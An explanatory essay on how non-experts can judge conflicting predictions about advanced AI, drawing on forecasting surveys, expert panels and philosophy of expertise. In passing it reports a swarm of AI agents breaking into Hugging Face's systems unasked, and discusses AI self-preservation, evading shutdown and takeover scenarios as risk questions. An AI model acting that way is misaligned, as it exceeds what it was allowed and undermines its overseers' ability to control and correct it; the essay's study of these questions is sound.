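# How non-experts can weigh conflicting predictions about advanced AI

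## The predictions that conflict and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Four American companies build the strongest ones: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). All four are trying to build systems far more capable than today's, and well-informed people publicly disagree about what would follow. Some predict that advanced AI will kill everyone. Others expect it to cure most diseases and make energy plentiful, and still others expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

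A *forecast* is a claim about the future definite enough that events could show it right or wrong, and forecasters often give it as a probability. It *resolves* when the outcome becomes known and someone can score it. "A drug that AI designed will win American approval by 2030" can resolve, but "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and forecasts vary with the definition used. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The journalist Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that this term also lacks a precise definition. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though the exact event and the deadline vary by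 speaker. A *superforecaster* is someone who scored unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Most predictions about AI cover a much longer period.

### Catastrophe

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the present systems. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, popularized it with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the retelling in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), an AI that reached superintelligence could keep improving itself in a runaway loop. If its builders had failed to match its goals to human values, it could do enormous harm without malice, because those goals gave no weight to human welfare. In Bostrom's example, a stationery company tells an AI system to make as many paper clips as possible, and the system ends up turning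 all available matter, including people, into paper clips or the facilities for making them. The research field of *alignment* tries to prevent such outcomes by getting AI systems to aim at what their makers intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, hold the most uncompromising version of this view. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Their colleague Aaron Scher put the view more mildly in November 2026, telling TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that with current methods and understanding, superintelligence "would go catastrophically wrong". Neither the title nor Scher's statement includes a date.

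Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that helped make modern AI possible, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Prospect's sceptical essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, he called an estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". The estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and so works on the problem he was describing. Hubinger qualified his estimate in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

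### Abundance

The boldest predictions of plenty come from the people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most carefully argued one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. The essay describes a world with "powerful AI" (a term he prefers to AGI) and explicitly assumes that everything goes right. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. His central prediction, quoted by the blogger Manton (2024) in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, is that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10.

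Amodei bases his prediction on how much greater intelligence speeds up a task, and he thinks it would speed up biology a great deal. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but 25 years passed before anyone realized that it could edit genes in general. So he expects that having many more talented researchers, human or otherwise, could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. He still predicts years rather than weeks, because cells grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, and the law constrains clinical trials, and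 intelligence can't do much to speed these up. The tenfold figure has the least support. The 25-year delay is good evidence that biologists miss discoveries, but it doesn't show how many remain to be found, and Amodei himself says that the essay consists of guesses.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, hedges less. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post of June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He predicted that systems that work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, that robots that do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s (excerpted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the word "singularity". In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would in effect merge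 around 2045, which he called the singularity (Fortune, 2026).

In a December 2024 post, Musk put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". The Forecasting Research Institute later collected the post along with other executives' predictions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that the change from AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster.

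These men are optimistic about AI but also see serious risks. Amodei writes at length about how AI could go badly wrong. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz recalled on television asking Musk the odds that AI destroys humanity, and that Musk answered 10 to 20%. It is therefore harder to sort the speakers into kinds than their predictions.

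### Slow change

The third view takes its usual name from "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that a method that works in a laboratory changes the economy only after someone builds useful products on it and people, firms and public bodies adopt them. Adoption means redesigning jobs, retraining staff and, where mistakes are dangerous, satisfying regulators. Product development and adoption took decades with earlier technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades with AI, even if laboratory progress continues at its current pace. They also expect people to stay in control, with a growing part of human work consisting of directing and checking AI systems.

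Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, holds a similar view, with a different emphasis. TVW reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is a few organisations capturing AI and controlling it centrally, because AI will stand between people and nearly everything they read. He is therefore predicting a familiar kind of political problem on a larger scale.

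### September 2026

For years this argument took place mostly among specialists, until a resignation brought it to everyone else. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel.

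Coxon's claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake. Under that pressure, he said, researchers see the hazard and carry on because they think a rival would otherwise get there first. Coxon also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger's reply the next day gave a figure of more than 10% within the next decade, whereas Coxon's thread had given no percentage. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

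Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek international agreement. In the same essay he repeated his prediction that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but he now counted those years from the present,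 whereas in 2024 he had counted them from the arrival of powerful AI.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him, while President Trump refused a slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this support involved little commitment: Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, and Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." Days earlier, Musk had called the uproar over Coxon a "psy op", a long-planned manipulation of public opinion, as Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Ough also reports a wider suspicion that alarm helps the companies commercially.

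Newspapers then wrote about the dispute from the layperson's point of view. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers. The news site Zeteo published a piece by Soares arguing that the threat is real. The next day it published a rebuttal, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, in which the technology critic Marx compared the extinction scenario to the plot of a science fiction film. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether there was still any point in paying into a pension.

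The pension column also shows how a forecast can change before it reaches the public. Hubinger's probability was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The column combined it with Coxon's deadline and reported a chance of more than 10% by 2030, so readers who took the pension question seriously were relying on a ten-year probability applied to four years. O'Connell, in the same newspaper, attributed the 10% to Coxon, whose thread contains no percentage.

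The disagreement continued through the autumn. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency". TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* lists his statement among a series of warnings, several of them about AI breaking the encryption that protects banks and governments. Its columnist, who acknowledged not working in AI, had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on earth.

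### The bodies that collect forecasts

Executives and campaigners make the most prominent predictions, but their views may not be typical, so some organisations ask larger groups. AI Impacts, a research project in California, surveys researchers who have published at the main machine-learning conferences, and has repeated many of its questions over several years. The claim that the typical AI researcher sees about a 10% chance of human extinction usually comes from these surveys, though the figure varies with the wording of the question.

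The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make and score forecasts. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people a new set of questions each month. The institute plans to score their answers as the outcomes become known. At launch the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

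In LEAP's first results, the experts predicted much less progress than the executives. On average they gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. They gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. Their median prediction for 2040 was that AI would be a "technology of the century", as significant as electricity or the car. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, but the experts also gave a 32% chance to an impact at least as large as that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

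The experts in LEAP disagree widely, but a speaker's field is a poor guide to which side he or she will take. There is little evidence, for example, that economists tend to doubt and engineers tend to believe. When the institute compared the expert groups two at a time on each question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

### The layperson's position

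The Irish Times quotes Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, as writing that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". She concludes that they reveal little about the world. She is right that estimates this far apart cannot all be good, but some may still be better than others, and a person with a decision to make would like to know which.

A layperson cannot use credentials to tell who is right, because a Nobel laureate, the heads of the leading AI companies, Princeton computer scientists and a former chief scientist of Meta are spread across all sides. Non-experts also cannot wait to see which predictions come true, because the events are years or decades away and some decisions have to be made sooner. A 30-year-old worker has to choose this year whether to retrain and how much to put into a pension that pays out in the 2060s, and American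 voters will choose between candidates who want to ban superintelligence and candidates who want to build it first.

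## Which predictions contradict each other and which only seem to

Some of these predictions only seem to conflict. Two forecasts contradict each other when they concern the same event, deadline and conditions, and their probabilities cannot both be well founded. A probability is harder to contradict than a plain statement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain in Dublin tomorrow and another gives 70%. If it rains, neither was wrong, since both allowed for rain. But if they worked from the same pressure charts, at least one of them has misread the charts, which can't support both numbers. If they worked from different charts, both numbers may be reasonable until each forecaster sees the other's charts. A gap between 10% and 12% would hardly change what anyone does, so it isn't worth calling a contradiction.

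Two predictions about different events can contradict each other if one event includes the other. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe as a whole. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance this century therefore contradicts someone who gives all catastrophes, including extinction, a 5% chance over the same period.

### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

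Three of the September 2026 posts reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) make different claims, though they sound like one warning. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade. Hubinger, the only one to give a probability, estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than people, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. His claim is broader than Hubinger's because it includes outcomes that leave people alive.

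The probability someone gives can depend heavily on which event they are asked about. A commenter on a Forecasting Research Institute study thought AI was perhaps a fifth as likely to cause extinction as to cause extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone with that view could give a 20% chance of extremely bad outcomes in one interview and a 4% chance of extinction in another without having changed their mind.

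Reports can change a prediction's deadline just as easily. Like the Irish Times, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) moved Hubinger's probability to 2030. It quoted his words correctly, but a few lines later described them as a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Axios opened its report by saying that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. Hubinger doesn't think the risk is the same in every year, because he worries less about existing models than about future ones that improve themselves. His own figure for 2030 could be above or below 4%, and it can't be worked out from what he posted.

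Many predictions also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that everyone will die if governments stop everyone from building superintelligence. Amodei's essay on curing diseases assumes that everything goes right. A reader could believe both that superintelligence built with current methods would be lethal and that powerful AI would cure most diseases if it turned out to be safe. The writers do contradict each other about whether it can turn out safe. Amodei claims that careful work can make the risks very small, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can do this with methods like today's.

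A starker case comes from two economists who answered different questions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios include economic growth of up to 18% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that Acemoglu estimated the effect of the near-term adoption he considers realistic, while Korinek modeled an economy in which AGI already exists. Acemoglu could accept Korinek's model and still publish his own figure. The two may well disagree about how likely AGI is, but readers can't tell that from these figures.

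Finally, people can mistake a probability for a flat assertion. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with an almost 90% chance of survival, so he may not disagree with someone who says "AI probably won't kill us". Shendruk's table of well-known people's p(doom) lists Altman's as "greater than 0%", which contradicts only the view that a catastrophe is impossible.

### One view, three headlines

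An economist might give a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, a 30% chance that it brings abundance, and a 60% chance that it does neither and spreads gradually, as electricity did. These predictions are consistent because she treats the outcomes as mutually exclusive and her probabilities add up to 100%. An editor could accurately headline an interview with her "Economist warns AI could end civilisation", "AI may end scarcity by 2050, economist says", or "AI will probably be just another technology". But someone who saw these headlines in different newspapers, attributed to different people, would think three experts disagreed.

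She could also reasonably spend her career on the 10% chance of catastrophe, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Someone would contradict her only by giving one of the outcomes a clearly different probability, such as a 60% or zero chance of catastrophe.

Real forecasters hold views like this. Shendruk's table lists Amodei, who wrote the most careful prediction of abundance, as giving a 10 to 25% chance of doom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on LEAP spread their probabilities over several levels of impact. In April and May 2026 they gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans.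 That leaves about 30% for anything smaller. From this one forecast, a writer who believes in slow change can truthfully report that experts think the electricity comparison the most likely, and a writer who expects upheaval can truthfully report that they see a 35% chance of something on the scale of agriculture or beyond.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction about AI can change what people do about AI. If a warning leads to regulation that prevents a disaster, the absence of the disaster doesn't show that the warning was mistaken. There is some evidence that forecasters take this into account. In a Forecasting Research Institute study in spring 2023, six participants who were worried about AI lowered their estimates of the risk. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

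Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, as in the competition that Coxon described. If every company predicts a race and acts on that prediction, the companies will race.

A forecaster who says "20% if development continues unchecked" doesn't contradict one who says "2%, because governments will step in". They may agree completely about the technology and differ about politics. They may not even differ about politics, since the first hasn't said what governments will do. Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking for the effect of a policy separately from the forecast itself. Karger and colleagues did this for the economy, asking economists what growth would be and then how much each of six policies would change it. The median economist thought a large retraining programme would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in 2030.

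### How wording moves the answer

Some contradictions arise within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which described full automation in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the predicted dates for the two should be close together. Both descriptions concern what is feasible, so slow adoption can't explain a gap between the dates.

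The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of mastering every occupation only by 2116, a larger gap than the survey team had expected. The previous year's survey had put the date for tasks at 2060, so the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, while a year of rapid progress, in which ChatGPT appeared, moved it by 13. One journalist could write that AI researchers expect full automation within a generation and another that they expect it next century, both citing the same survey. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026, so these dates are no longer the latest, but they still show clearly how much the answer depends on the question.

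The format of the answer can also change the prediction. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when giving a percentage. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. A researcher at the institute has argued that this happens because very small probabilities are especially hard to measure, and that answers to ordinary questions depend less on format. That seems fair, but many people would give extinction a very small probability.

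LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates are later than the executives' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale to customers and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Amodei's "powerful AI" doesn't have to beat good professionals in every office job or meet a price limit, so it could exist years before LEAP's AGI.

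The date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. The institute first asked for the probability that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Only then did it ask in which year, supposing that this happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and their overall chance reaches 50% some years later. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate answers don't multiply exactly.)

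The same arithmetic shows a real contradiction between the experts and Musk. The experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. Musk puts the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". These are different events, and LEAP would not count an AI that nobody sells. But an AI more intelligent than all of humanity would almost certainly soon outperform a good accountant, so no plausible reading of the definitions can reconcile near-certainty by 2030 with 20% by 2039.

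The LEAP experts' figures of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 and 28% for "slow" progress are predicted shares of votes, although they first appeared as probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, an expert who answered 23% for "rapid" could be certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario.

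Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, among them the blogger titotal, pointed this out in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. A researcher at the institute defended the question, arguing that a later vote makes it possible to score answers that otherwise couldn't be scored. Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The researcher replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so those who expected less could still choose "slow". This answers the complaint, but it also means that a vote for "slow" can come from someone who expects almost no progress.

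### Where experts do contradict each other

Some predictions do contradict each other. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Public statements like these seldom contain enough detail to check that both people mean the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided that problem in its 2023 study by giving both sides the same definition.

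The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The institute defined collapse as world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population staying below one million, for at least a million years. The median estimate was initially 25% among the worried participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Both groups were forecasting the same event, by the same deadline and under the same conditions, yet the worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

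Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups also expected similar technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

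The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The institute asked about a broader set of disasters, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population, or makes people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The sceptics' median was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. So the two sides disagree a great deal about speed and less about the eventual danger. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one participant wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

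The two groups remained divided partly because they had different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants began from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Both starting points are reasonable generalisations from the past, but they draw on different sets of cases, and no fact about AI settles which set it belongs to. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

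The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The institute illustrates this with a worried participant whose estimate starts at 25%. She thinks some reassuring development has a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, must be 25%, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now. So even an informative question like this one will most likely leave her slightly more worried.

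One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would either alarm the sceptics or reassure the worried group, but the institute expected it to reduce the gap between the median pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, two of the most common topics in public argument, were weak cruxes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics said would change their minds, since they asked for demonstrations in real systems, though breaking into a company is not the same as an AI copying itself to escape its operators.

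These findings come from a small group that the institute chose because its members disagreed. They show how far discussion can move such people, but not how common either view is. The institute found the worried experts through suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom had long worried about AI.

Field surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that their opinions tended to fall into two patterns. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.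 Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

These patterns are correlations between opinions, and the experts don't fall neatly into two camps. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, but a debate between one speaker from each side would leave that position out.

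Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of his respondents had a fair knowledge of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents who knew the research on supervising highly capable AI, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the worry may come before the knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read this research. Field also gave his respondents a short passage to read, which barely changed their views. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against his explanation, because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments, could restate them, and remained sceptical. Field's sample also has problems, since only about 10% of the people he emailed replied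 and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how a given level of capability will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, and smaller groups of AI experts and superforecasters, about three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast growth and other economic measures,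 both overall and assuming each scenario occurs.

The researchers combined the forecasts and divided their variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. The table gives the results for economic growth in 2030 and for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
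| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the economists' disagreement was about the effects of AI. In their forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounted for more than 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The method doesn't guarantee this result, as Karger and colleagues show with two invented forecasters. These two expect growth of 6 or 8% in the rapid scenario and about 2% otherwise, and the difference between scenarios produces 89% of the spread. The real economists expected the scenarios to matter much less, with median forecasts for 2030 of 2.0% growth if progress is slow and 3.3% if it is rapid.

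The largest number in the table reflects economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, which accounts for most of the spread, rather than disagreement between them. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% in 2030, with a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 4%. Two such economists could publish forecasts of 2% and 3% and each still think the other's number quite possible, even if newspapers report a dispute.

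Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 review of growth forecasts, writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Karger and colleagues concede that two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI with different capabilities, in which case some of what they counted as disagreement about effects is really about AI. They think this matters little, because the economists' written explanations departed from the scenarios in similar ways, usually by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. Even in the rapid scenario, no group they surveyed forecast growth near the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss. Economists may therefore disagree with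 one another mainly about AI's effects, but with the most excited technologists about its capabilities as well.

The economists in this study disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace the ones it takes over, and how governments will respond. Most AI news is about what the newest model can do, but a better model would settle little of this disagreement.

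## How a non-expert can judge between experts

Some conflicts between predictions remain even after careful reading has cleared up differences in wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, for example, the worried participants ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Someone who can't follow the technical arguments still has to decide how much weight to give each side. Plato's *Charmides* raises a similar problem when Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

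### Goldman's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject, or none she trusts enough to use, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Another expert could test the two by comparing their answers with her own, but the novice can't. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better, and he compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

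What a non-expert learns about an expert's reliability is *indirect evidence*. *Direct evidence* bears on the question itself. A laboratory test showing that an AI system could copy itself to another computer would be direct evidence about the danger. Learning that the tester owned shares in a rival company would be indirect evidence about how far to trust the test.

Goldman lists five places where a novice might look:

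1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. agreement by other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Arguments can supply either kind of evidence, while the other four sources supply only the indirect kind. Agreement counts for less when the experts copied their views from one another. Goldman thinks track records may be the best source, but few of the important forecasts about AI have resolved. *Track Records*, by Alice Huang, also presents a computer model in which even complete and public records can fail to reveal the real experts. A reader can examine arguments, credentials and interests now, before the forecasts resolve.

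### Arguments and fluency

A novice can get direct evidence from an argument only if she is justified in accepting its premises and sees that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls statements *exoteric* if the novice can check whether they are true and *esoteric* if she can't. In the AI dispute, the claim that OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is exoteric, because anyone can confirm it. Whether the break-in means that stronger systems will escape human control is esoteric, as is most of what the two sides disagree about.

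A novice can still watch how the experts argue. One expert may answer every piece of evidence the other brings, while the other never manages an answer. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*. The novice can't judge whether the answers are any good, but greater knowledge of the field is one plausible explanation for the pattern. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because coaching can produce both.

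The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks coaching undermines the test. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even when she has no real answer, and an audience that can't follow the content wouldn't notice. Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Fluency would be good evidence only if people who are right were usually more fluent than people who are wrong. But television producers and conference organisers tend to invite fluent speakers for both sides, so the audience sees little difference in fluency, whoever is right.

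Thomas Grundmann's *Experts* describes a German television talk show from January 2019, in which a chest physician and an epidemiologist debated whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm people at concentrations near the legal limit. The physician was quick and appealed to common sense, arguing that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and would die within months if the official warnings were right. The epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited numbers from many studies. Both were professors, and the physician came across as slightly more convincing. But he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, while the epidemiologist had and shared the view of the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field. Viewers could have learned all this from Wikipedia. Grundmann concludes that debating skill deserves no substantial weight.

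The physician also had an argument that fits in one sentence, which is a great advantage on television. Both sides of the AI dispute have arguments like this, such as "We can always switch it off" and "a more intelligent species usually wins." Listeners may find them convincing mostly because they are short, so their appeal is little evidence that they are right.

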